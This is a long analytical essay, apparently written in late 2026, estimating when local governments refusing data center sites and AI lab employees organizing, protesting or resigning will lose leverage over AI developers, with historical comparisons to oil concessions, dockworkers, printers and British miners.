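These totals also count projects that moved or were redesigned along with those that were abandoned. In August 2025, the city of Tucson refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The builder kept the same land, just outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. If half of the canceled investment came back in a similar way, the lasting loss would be between 4% and 5%. By late 2026, local refusals had probably stopped less than a tenth of planned American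 capacity for good (the author's estimate), while the new governors could delay two-fifths of that capacity.

Investors seem to have taken the second number more seriously. Stock and Thornton report that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% two days after the election. But Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, so some of the fall may reflect fear of federal regulation or taxes.

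### What oil companies learned about sunk money

The economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a mining or oil company invests, it can choose among countries and risks finding nothing, so a host government offers generous terms. Once the company has drilled its wells and laid its pipelines, it can't move them. By then the risk that justified the generous terms has passed and the government has learned how the business works, so it asks for more.

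Oil-producing countries did this repeatedly. Venezuela raised royalties and taxes in 1943 so that the state would get about half of the profits, and Saudi Arabia won a similar split from American-owned Aramco in 1950. In 1970 Libya targeted Occidental, a smaller American firm that got nearly all its foreign oil there, because the largest companies could replace Libyan oil with oil from elsewhere. Libya cut Occidental's permitted output until it accepted a higher price and a higher tax rate, and the other companies soon had to follow.

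Iran had tried to take more in 1951, when it nationalized the fields of the British-controlled Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The major companies boycotted Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's exports almost stopped, but its former customers still got nearly all the oil they needed. After a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister in 1953, Iran accepted a deal with a consortium of foreign companies for half of the profits, the share its neighbors were already getting.

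Investors in both Libya and Iran had put money into oil operations they couldn't move. Libya won because Occidental couldn't replace the Libyan oil, while Iran lost because its opponents could replace Iranian oil. A government that hosts data centers therefore needs to know how quickly a developer could replace the computing power, and most hosts are in a position closer to Iran's. A developer can send much of its work over a network to a campus in another state, if that campus has room, and it can also truck the chips away.

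Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the owner has to keep deciding whether to install new ones at a site. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in 1987 and found that hosts did not regularly gain the stronger bargaining position, because they kept needing new technology from the investor. A data center combines an immovable building with equipment that needs regular replacement, so it falls somewhere between an oil field and a factory.

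### Leverage in the permit

Garimella (2026) argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that the public's leverage comes from what it can still refuse. For the first time in 20 years, he writes, ordinary people control things that large technology companies need: land, zoning and permits. Companies may not be able to buy residents' consent, because residents see bigger incentives as a warning sign. On this view, a town loses its leverage when it approves a data center campus, and the public as a whole loses most of its leverage once the industry has enough computing power.

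A permit loses its value as leverage when growth in demand slows, and that doesn't happen at any fixed amount of capacity. Suppose developers use 10 gigawatts and want 20 a year later. If every town refuses them new sites, they get half of what they wanted. If some years later they use 100 gigawatts and want 120, the same refusal leaves them only a sixth short. But if they want to double their 100 gigawatts, refusal again leaves them with half of what they want.

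Both predictions can be right. An individual host may be able to charge more once a data center is built, as Vernon expected, while the public loses power to limit the industry because refusing a new data center affects a smaller part of it.

### One site before and after construction

Suppose a hypothetical campus the size of the one proposed in Janesville, with invented finances, costs $8 billion to build and earns $1.2 billion a year before local taxes and any increase in power rates. Investors want 10% a year on their money, or $800 million, which leaves $400 million. A rival site would leave them $300 million. The host can therefore ask for at most the difference, $100 million a year, and less if several towns are competing.

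Once the campus is running, the owner can't recover most of the money it spent. Suppose it could sell or reuse $2 billion worth of equipment. If it left, it would earn $200 million a year on that money plus the $300 million from the rival site, for a total of $500 million. Staying is better as long as the host takes less than $700 million a year, seven times the earlier maximum.

No real host could charge that much, but the tools in the table above would let it charge part of that amount. If the campus draws 80% of its full power on average, it uses about 5.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs the owner $56 million a year. A 1.5% property tax on $8 billion, charged after an exemption runs out, costs another $120 million a year. Two more cents for power plus the full property tax would cost $232 million a year, which is more than double what the host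 could have demanded at the start, and the owner would still stay.

The town would receive only part of the increase. State commissions regulate most utilities' rates, and the extra payments would mainly help other electricity customers. Many builders also insist on contracts that fix their taxes for years. States have more room to raise what builders pay. Texas's legislature, for example, could reduce the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, which costs close to $3.3 billion according to research Ruddock cites.

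A host government can also lose leverage by coming to depend on data center revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, relies on them for more than a third of its general revenue. A county in that position can still raise taxes a little, but it can hardly threaten to close data centers, because its schools would lose the money. It has become less able to act even as the builders' sunk costs have risen.

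A bigger limit is that the $232 million gives an AI developer no reason to change how it trains or tests its models. If the developer earns $8 billion a year from the computing power on this campus, and the owner passes on the whole increase, the developer loses about 3% of that revenue, which it will pay. A host could ask for safety terms instead of money, but American courts require the conditions on a building permit to relate to the project's effects, such as traffic or water use. A town that made a permit depend on how OpenAI tested a model would probably lose in court. States have more freedom to attach such terms to a tax exemption, since nobody is entitled to one.

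### Ways around a refusal

| Way out | Position in late 2026 | Earliest useful date (the author's estimate) | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas power | In use | Already useful | State air regulators, city or county |
| More computing per watt | Steady improvement | Already useful | Almost nobody |
| Foreign sites | First very large campuses under way | 2027 to 2028 | Host governments, US export officials |
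| Federal land | Government chose four sites in 2025 | 2028 | State air regulators and utility commissions |
| Federal law overriding local bans | Little prospect in the new Congress | 2029 | Congress, later courts |
| Data centers in orbit | Small prototypes | 2035 | Federal launch and radio regulators |

On-site power lets a builder avoid years of waiting for a grid connection and removes the utility from the negotiations. Thomas points out that on-site power also brings in a different official, because a gas plant needs an air permit, often from an agency that answers to the governor. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) adds that gas plants attract opposition too. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centers to supply their own energy as a condition of building, which would protect other customers' bills but leave the utility commission with less to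 withhold.

Hosts can do less about better chips than about any other way developers can reduce their need for new sites. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a campus that replaced all its chips after five years could do more than five times as much computing on the same power, without a new building. But developers' demand for computing has been growing faster than chip efficiency, so they still want more sites.

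A developer that builds abroad avoids American voters but comes to depend on foreign governments. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, whose rulers don't face elections and can approve a site quickly. But projects planned in the United States total more than 380 gigawatts, so replacing them would take hundreds of campuses that size. Other democracies may not be much easier to build in than Ohio, since TechSpot reports that opposition has spread to Europe, Australia and South Africa. And any country that hosts a large share of a developer's computing could later use that position to demand better terms, as Libya did with Occidental.

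Builders on federal land can mostly ignore local zoning. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Builders there still need power and, if they generate it themselves, usually state air permits. A law that overrode local bans everywhere would help builders far more, but Democrats will control Congress from January, and some of their leading House members have called for a national moratorium on new data centers. A new Congress and president in 2029 could change the prospects for such a law.

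Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors to object to them. Google said in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. It estimated that launch prices might fall enough by the mid-2030s that powering computers in orbit would cost about as much as powering them on the ground. Elon Musk expects orbital computing to become competitive much sooner. His company SpaceX builds the rockets and the data centers, so he knows the costs well but also has an interest in sounding optimistic.

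### Neighbors and AI

The public may also be refusing data centers for reasons that have little to do with AI. Residents mostly complain about water, noise and electricity bills, and the measures they passed address those complaints. A new rule in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any very large development, such as one that covers over 50 acres or draws over 20 megawatts, so it would apply equally to a steel mill. If residents have no other objections, builders can win them over with quieter fans and cheaper power, or build in less populated areas.

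Garimella thinks local effects don't fully explain the opposition to data centers. He points to polls in which about 70% of people in both parties oppose data centers whether or not they live near one, and notes that the facts on electricity bills mostly favored the industry up to 2024. Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, sees a mass movement against large technology companies that has found a target it can reach. The polls suggest that opposition extends well beyond the neighbors, but they don't show that opponents would turn down a good local settlement to slow AI. So far, nearly all their demands have been local.

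In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that voters should take on the larger problem with AI, though he accepts that they understand it only vaguely. He reasons that AI companies have invested so much that they can recover it only by selling at enormous scale, most likely as a cheap substitute for office workers. This would reduce workers' income and governments' tax revenue, and if the companies fail, he expects them to demand a public rescue. A town that keeps out a data center avoids the noise but is still exposed to both outcomes. Huq therefore wants states to make technology companies pay the social costs of their data centers, as a step towards national rules.

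Developers' ability to relocate is another reason to act beyond the local level. Grossmann (2026), in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, notes that the powerful tend to push harms onto people who can't effectively object. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before anyone has proposed a project, as Boise later did. If well-organized places all act first, the remaining sites will be in places that most need the money and can demand the least. A statewide pause makes relocating harder, and a pause covering both Texas and Georgia would limit developers' options much more than pauses on the same number of acres in scattered towns.

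### When hosts will lose their hold

In the United States, the public's leverage from refusing new sites was probably still growing in late 2026 and will probably begin to decline between 2028 and 2034 (the author's estimate). The decline would come early in that range if the new governors settle for lower power bills and better tax terms in 2027 and builders finish most of what they have started. It would come late if developers keep wanting to double their computing power every year or two and several large states hold out together. The public's power to collect more money from existing campuses will probably decline later, between 2035 and 2045 (the author's estimate), as the buildings age and owners gain more places to put new chips.

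The most useful figure to watch is the share of canceled projects that reappear elsewhere within two years. If most do, the refusals mostly just delay developers, and the range for new sites should move earlier. It should also move earlier if developers' demand for power levels off, or if foreign campuses begin to supply a large part of their computing. A pause in Texas that lasted beyond 2028 would move it later. The range would also move later if a state gave a tax exemption only to data centers whose tenants accepted outside safety testing, and the tenants agreed. Hosts would then be using their leverage over buildings to change what developers do inside them.

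## How long AI developers will need their own staff

An AI developer's employees can refuse to do its work, just as a town can refuse to host its data center. These employees are few compared with ChatGPT's more than one billion monthly users. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the data firm Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies.

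Losing one of those employees can cost a developer far more than losing a customer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas left Google to found the startup Character.ai (Fortune, 2026). Google rehired them in 2024 through a deal in which it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the startup's technology. More than 11 million people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to bring in that much. The price overstates what the two were worth, because Google was also buying a license, but no consumer campaign has cost a developer close to that much. Shazeer, by then a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left again in June 2026 to join OpenAI.

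Moves like his shift talent from one developer to another. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Like customers who switch chatbots, staff who leave for a rival don't slow the industry down. To slow it, staff at several developers would have to refuse work at the same time.

### What staff ask for

Employees often use their leverage for their own benefit. In July 2026, union leaders brought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That was about seven times the number who had signed a letter against military work in April.

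The most successful staff revolt at an AI developer was also the one that least clearly benefited the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. The employees who signed argued that the board had endangered the company's mission. They also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

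Staff leverage serves the public when employees tell outsiders what a company is doing, or when they demand something that outsiders want and can't get for themselves, such as limits on surveillance. More than 1,300 employees made such a demand when they signed the July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI development, but they did not threaten to stop work.

### Four protests

| Protest | Demand | Signatures | Exits | Result |
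|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should stop analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon | About 4,000 | About a dozen people resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Altman | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Nearly everyone threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs | Altman returned and most of the board left |
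| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should hold to Anthropic's limits on military use | Hundreds, from both companies | No organized threat to leave | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within days, Google in April |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Google should refuse classified military work | About 600 | A few people resigned, after the deal | Google signed |

The threat behind the signatures explains these results better than the number of signatures does. OpenAI's board faced losing almost all its staff within days, and the employees risked little because Microsoft would hire them all. The signers of the two 2026 letters asked their employers to give something up but didn't say what would happen if the answer was no.

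Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to get far fewer people to make the missing threat to leave. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which Turner thought would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he didn't expect Google to care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but thought ten people it would struggle to replace might be enough, or perhaps even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In his shorter account for Transformer, Turner says explicitly that he wanted Dean to threaten to leave.

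About 250 of Turner's colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them, and several senior employees signaled that they would back him if he confronted Pichai. Turner also used his vacation to write 25 pages of contract terms so that Dean would have something specific to demand. Dean and other Google researchers publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that their support added to some officials' fear that Google might back out of a deal, as it had in 2018. But Google signed in April, with restrictions that Turner says aren't binding.

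Turner infers from those weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, but he can't be certain. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so Google would have had to give up the deal.

One of his reasons for relying on a single person was that Google could split a larger group by offering its members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Suppose each of ten senior researchers has an 80% chance of turning down such a bonus. A plan that needs all ten has an 11% chance of surviving the offers, while a plan that needs one particular researcher has an 80% chance. If any seven of the ten are enough, the chance is 88%. This assumes that they decide independently, although one acceptance might well discourage the others from refusing. A group that can lose a few members can therefore be more reliable than one person, provided that its members trust one another.

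Turner left in June, without another job. At first he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, a director in Android security. By August, several employees had publicly cited the deal as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean also left that month, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the company that Dean and several colleagues are starting. Threatening to leave before Google signed the contract might have affected it, but leaving afterward no longer could.

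### Whether staff were stronger in 2018

Current and former Google employees think they have lost leverage since Project Maven, and they blame cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Signature counts seem to support the claim that they have lost leverage. About 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the Maven letter, but only about 0.3% signed the April 2026 letter.

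Conceding to staff had also become much more expensive for Google. Its head of cloud computing told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only $9 million, although the company hoped it would lead to more. In 2026 the Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and Google had antitrust cases and many other government contracts to worry about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff could threaten Google with an expected loss of $100 million in both years. Google would give up a $9 million contract to avoid that loss, but it wouldn't risk $1 billion of government business, so staff would win the first dispute and lose the second with the same leverage. A DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that staff pressure had always worked by making controversial projects cost more than they were worth.

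Management had also learned from 2018. In February 2025, more than a year before the deal, Google removed its public promise not to build AI for weapons, so protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking a current policy. It never announced the deal to its employees, and Turner heard about it late at night in a group chat.

A demand that the company can easily grant is a better test of whether staff have become weak. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, used sick leave and vacation to stop work the day after the deal became public. When she resigned in October, she published her employment contract, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of her life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend that clause in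 existing contracts. Her well-publicized resignation may have brought this about, even though 600 signatures failed to stop the Pentagon deal.

Comparing 2018 with 2026 therefore gives some evidence that Google's employees had become less willing or able to act together, but almost no evidence that Google needed its AI researchers less. The amount it was paying to keep them suggests it needed them more.

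### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to form the first union at a frontier AI developer. They want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Their plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

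Reports differ on how far DeepMind staff have got in unionizing. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, writes that DeepMind researchers voted to unionize in April. Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted, and 98% of them backed asking Google for recognition. Google said in May that nobody had yet voted to unionize. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) confirms that management rejected the request on May 19 but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If those talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognize a union.

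On December 1, Google still had not recognized the union. Steinhorn expected a ballot of all eligible staff "soon", without giving a date. She puts the number of eligible staff at 1,200, while Nolan put it at around 1,000 in May. The difference might come from hiring or from a disagreement over who is eligible. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the two sides had clashed over eligibility by August. The separate agreement that Stan describes lets another union, Prospect, recruit among Google's 7,000 British employees, but it gives no union the right to negotiate for them.

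The union needs more votes for recognition than against it. If half of the 1,200 staff vote, 301 people could win recognition for everyone. But a union with the active support of only a quarter of the staff couldn't credibly threaten to stop work on Gemini.

Union recognition might not cover military contracts, the issue that started the campaign. Google said it had refused to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Steinhorn reports that management considers military contracts outside the scope of bargaining. That position has some basis in law, because compulsory recognition in Britain obliges an employer to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. The right to refuse a project may be the union's most practical demand, because British law protects strikers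 when a dispute is mainly about matters such as their working conditions or duties. A dispute over which projects an employee must work on fits that description better than a dispute over whether Google should cancel a contract.

The organizers told Steinhorn that they want to unionize now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable too. They believe they are in a strong position. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving, and the technology changes so fast that new employees are hard to train. Liguori argues that developers couldn't withstand a strike because models like Gemini need constant maintenance.

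### How replaceable researchers are

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence against the organizers' confidence. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, based on the company's stock market filing, that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

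The first figure could mean that each engineer matters more, because the company now loses far more output when one stops work. But colleagues may also find it easier to cover for the absence. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 engineers strike. If each of the other 70 can temporarily do 10% more work, output falls by 23%. If they mostly direct AI systems and can each do 40% more, output falls by only 2%. A partial strike could therefore lose most of its effect even while the company still needs some engineers to supervise the work.

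The 26% figure is less reliable. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the research that Claude led. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead half of the work by February 2027. However, extrapolating from two estimates gives a poor forecast, and the remaining work is probably harder. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which suggests a slower handover.

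Experts surveyed in November and December 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected much slower change. The median expert thought AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level before the institute published the results. The median expert also expected the top AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee in 2040, up from $14.2 million in 2025. Anthropic was already worth more than that per employee in November 2026, when it was valued at $1.75 trillion and had far fewer than about 55,000 employees.

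A high value per employee could mean that the employees are replaceable, but it could equally mean that a great deal depends on each of them, as it does on the last workers in a largely automated warehouse. The institute's forecast for very small companies is more informative. The median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032. Those companies might only use other developers' models, though, and training a leading model may take many more people. Experts also thought that people with a year's experience or less would make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023, so junior staff are likely to lose leverage first.

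Google's loss of leading researchers over the summer looks like a natural experiment. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system, AlphaFold, and Shazeer left within a few days of each other in June. In August, Dean and three other leading researchers left, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. On October 28, the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first among all models.

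This is weak evidence that Google could have done without them. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean left, so the people who left may already have done much of the important work. They left at different times, and Google was still hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one it lost (down from twelve in 2023), so other people, and not necessarily AI, filled the gaps. The previous model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates that summer, but DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the cause was an earlier failure to prioritize coding. The departures may also have slowed Gemini 4, and nobody outside Google can tell how good it would have been if those people had stayed. An organized walkout in the middle of a training run would have been a much harder test.

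### The twelve-month window

In early 2026 Dempsey, who doesn't work in AI safety, argued that staff who cared about safety had about twelve months of leverage left. He thought voluntary commitments, regulation and customers had all failed to restrain developers, leaving only the people who build the models to do so. They can make demands only while they are hard to replace. He reasoned that if AI could already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work and that share rose quickly, the shortage of safety researchers might last only 12 to 18 months. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public within 6 to 18 months, after which their managers would answer to investors who wanted growth.

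Dempsey regarded "We Will Not Be Divided" as the high point of staff power. It had a simple moral question, a clear opponent and support across companies, but it still failed. He didn't think employees would organize the same way over technical questions such as how to test a model for deception. He advised using the remaining time to make safety commercially valuable by building it into how companies certify AI systems for business use and how uninsurable liability is assigned when an autonomous system fails.

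Commenters criticized the argument from opposite sides. One thought developers paid for safety research mainly to keep their star researchers happy, so safety researchers had no leverage of their own to lose. In this commenter's view, the balance of power will change only when AI can replace the stars, and by then it will be too late to act. Another strongly disagreed that safety researchers were powerless and listed things they could still do. A third doubted that human safety work would still matter once AI could do such difficult research alone. Another complaint was that Dempsey used "safety" both for chatbots that lecture their users and for the prevention of disasters.

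The first objection is the most damaging. Dempsey partly accepted it in a note, writing that safety staff depend on other researchers who care about the issue and might leave over it. If so, his deadline applies to the wrong group. He also argued that safety research would be among the hardest work to automate fully, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage that ends within 18 months. The July statement by 1,300 employees also weakens his case, since it concerned the automation of AI research, a more technical subject than killer robots. But his forecast of a listing was right for Anthropic, and his twelve months don't end until early 2027.

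### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. By December 4 the price had risen about 45%, to roughly $120. At that price, an engineer might own shares worth about $6 million (50,000 shares) and be due to receive the same number again only if she stays. Before the listing, she could sell the shares she owned only when the company arranged a sale. Once she can sell them on the market, she can afford to resign on principle, although she would still give up the rest. Newly listed companies usually bar employees from selling for several months, so many of Anthropic's staff may be unable to sell until well into 2027.

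The listing also gives protesting employees a new way to hurt the company. At $120 a share, Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, so a staff revolt that lowered the price by 1% would cost shareholders about $22 billion. But the shares have already moved far more than that for ordinary reasons, and executives could ignore a brief fall. Employees with large holdings would also lose money, which gives them a reason to keep complaints private.

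A listing may also affect other companies. DeepMind employees told Nolan that many colleagues had moved to developers that hadn't yet listed, hoping to get rich when those developers did. Anthropic can no longer offer new hires that gain, so Google may find it easier to keep its staff and have less reason to make concessions to them. After two weeks of trading, it is too early to tell which of these effects will be largest. Dempsey's prediction that investors would crowd out staff remains plausible but untested.

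### When staff will lose their hold

Most engineers and researchers at frontier AI developers will probably lose most of their leverage between 2027 and 2030. This could happen as early as 2027 if a few supervisors can soon direct enough AI systems to keep work going through a strike. It could take until 2030 if research is hard to automate or unions recruit most of a laboratory's staff before then. Leading researchers will probably keep most of their leverage longer, losing it between 2029 and 2035, because choosing what to try next is harder to check, and so harder to automate, than writing code. Both ranges are the author's estimates. The number of leading researchers may shrink well before they lose their leverage, which would make each of them more powerful but leave fewer people inside the company who could warn the public about what it was doing.

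The best figure to watch is how much developers pay to keep leading researchers. If those payments fell sharply while AI revenue kept growing, the range for leading researchers should move earlier. The range for other staff should move earlier if a developer released a leading model on schedule during a long strike, or after cutting its research staff by half. Both ranges should move later if outside evaluators found that AI led much less research than developers reported. A law requiring named employees to approve each major training run would extend staff leverage, since a company would need their consent even if it no longer needed their work. At DeepMind, union recognition covering only pay and holidays would change little. But if a contract let researchers refuse military projects and Google then accepted a refusal, that would show staff could still win terms the public wanted.

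## Past bargains struck before and after the window closed

DeepMind's organizers want to bargain before AI makes researchers replaceable. Dockworkers on the US West Coast had the same idea in 1957, when they could still close every port from San Diego to Seattle. They accepted new machines in exchange for money and job security. New York's printers made a similar deal in 1974, two months after they learned that a newspaper could publish without them. British miners fought pit closures in 1984 and won no concessions.

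### Dockworkers

West Coast dockworkers could strike or refuse to change how they worked. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes work rules that their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won over the years. Under these rules, employers customarily assigned eight men to each ship's hold, kept sling loads to 2,100 pounds, and had dockworkers take pallets apart and rebuild them on the dock. Employers had to get rid of these rules before they could gain much from forklifts and pallets.

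Trucks and railroads were already taking coastal cargo from ships, and the union feared that blocking every change would lead the government to intervene. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that its members held in the rules. The two sides took three more years to agree on a price.

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers put $29 million into a fund, including $1.5 million from an earlier contract, to guarantee weekly pay and finance early retirement. They also promised that higher productivity would not lead to layoffs of fully registered men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The benefits went only to "present fully registered" men, so workers still on probation and anyone hired later got no share. If dockworkers broke the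 agreement by stopping work, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

These terms ran until July 1966. Trade had boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the fund still held $13 million. The union paid this out in bonuses of $1,200 a man, then accepted a contract with larger retirement payments but no pay guarantee. The guarantee soon became the term the union needed most, because containers cut the work sharply over the next few years. Dockworkers had to strike for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 to win one back. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* puts the new guarantee at 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for those on probation.

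Employers gained far more than the funds cost them. By Keesling's figures, dockworkers moved 0.84 tons an hour in 1960 and 4.70 in 1977. This increase saved employers almost $4.1 billion in labor, calculated at each year's wages. The funds agreed in 1960 and 1966 came to $63.5 million, about 1.5% of those savings. Dockworkers gained more from wages, since the cost of an hour's labor rose from $4.13 to $15.53 while consumer prices roughly doubled.

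The union's West Coast dock workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, but those who remained could still stop the ports. In 2024, full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*.

The dockworkers probably did well more because they could stop a port than because they settled early. Both unions had that power for as long as ships needed people to unload them. The East Coast union strongly resisted automation and also won a guaranteed annual income, as Levinson, a historian of the shipping container, points out. In 2005 a tax on containers was still financing payments to New York dockworkers.

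### Printers

Typographical Union No. 6 led a 114-day strike against New York's newspapers in 1962 and 1963 that kept 600 million papers from being printed, according to Sherman in *The Long Goodbye*. Publishers later gave the printers a veto over new automation equipment, a concession that Time's *Newspapers* says they soon regretted. When the owner of the New York Post tried to set type by computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, and she got rid of the computer instead, Time's *Unions* reports.

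The photocomposer, which sets type on film instead of in hot metal, eventually replaced the printers' skill. In September 1973 the union's president, Bertram Powers, disguised himself as an apprentice to inspect one at a trade show. When his members struck the Daily News the following May, they found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them, which History of Information describes as a "chilling surprise."

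The printers had known about automation for roughly a decade, but a single strike showed them how little they could now stop. They still got a good deal that July. Members voted 1,009 to 41 for an 11-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate fully, according to Time's *The Press*. In return, 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes received guaranteed jobs, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The Times set its last edition in hot metal on July 2, 1978.

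The publishers probably paid because getting a paper out during a strike is easier than permanently automating a newspaper. They wanted the union to release them from the automation rules it had won when it was stronger. Those rules kept some of their value after the strike threat had failed, an example of what Schmalz and colleagues call institutional power.

The guarantees could last for the rest of a printer's working life. Detroit printers had similar guarantees. After a strike that ended in 1997, the city's newspapers offered about 90 of them $70,000 each to retire, according to CWA, an American communications union. But the guarantees did nothing for people who might have entered the trade later. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) compares printers with four other groups of New York workers. Their unions had some success protecting members' jobs but less success preserving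 blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

### Miners

British miners dug the coal that produced most of the country's electricity. Their 1972 strike over pay caused power cuts, and they won. During their next strike, in 1974, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election and lost it.

A decade earlier the miners' leverage had seemed to be fading. According to Callinicos, the head of their union left a meeting with a minister in 1964 convinced that the government would switch power stations to oil. But oil prices soared in 1973 and coal became valuable again, so a forecast in 1964 that the miners' power had already peaked would have been wrong.

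In 1977 Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative politician, wrote a confidential plan for beating the miners. Saville (1985) lists its main points: build up stocks at power stations, prepare to import coal, encourage haulage firms to recruit non-union drivers, and let power stations burn oil as well as coal. Saville thought the Thatcher government began to carry out the plan within a year of taking office. *A War of Position?* argues instead that ministers had no clear plan and little confidence, and that they first stockpiled coal to deter a strike. Their retreat over pit closures in February 1981, when miners threatened to walk out, supports this account.

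By 1984 the government was better prepared, and the strike's timing and cause also favoured it. According to a biography of Thatcher discussed in the New Statesman (2014), officials had concluded in 1979 that a strike would suit the government best if it started in spring and concerned pit closures, which divided miners, rather than pay, which tended to unite them. The 1984 strike began in March over closures, and many miners kept working.

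Power stations then held 23 million tonnes of coal, down from a record 34 million the previous October, according to History Today's *How the Miners’ Strike Was Lost*. Assuming they normally burned roughly 1.5 million tonnes a week, the stock would have lasted 15 weeks. If other fuels halved the need for coal, it would have lasted 31 weeks, until about October. If working miners and importers also supplied 400,000 tonnes a week, it would have lasted 66 weeks, longer than the strike, which lasted about 51.

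Only the stock and the length of the strike are real figures in this example, but the other two sources, oil and coal from working miners, did matter. Oil supplied 44% of public electricity between April and December 1984, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 March 1985 vol 75 c12*, 1985). History Today stresses the coal that working miners produced. A more united strike might therefore have succeeded despite the same preparations.

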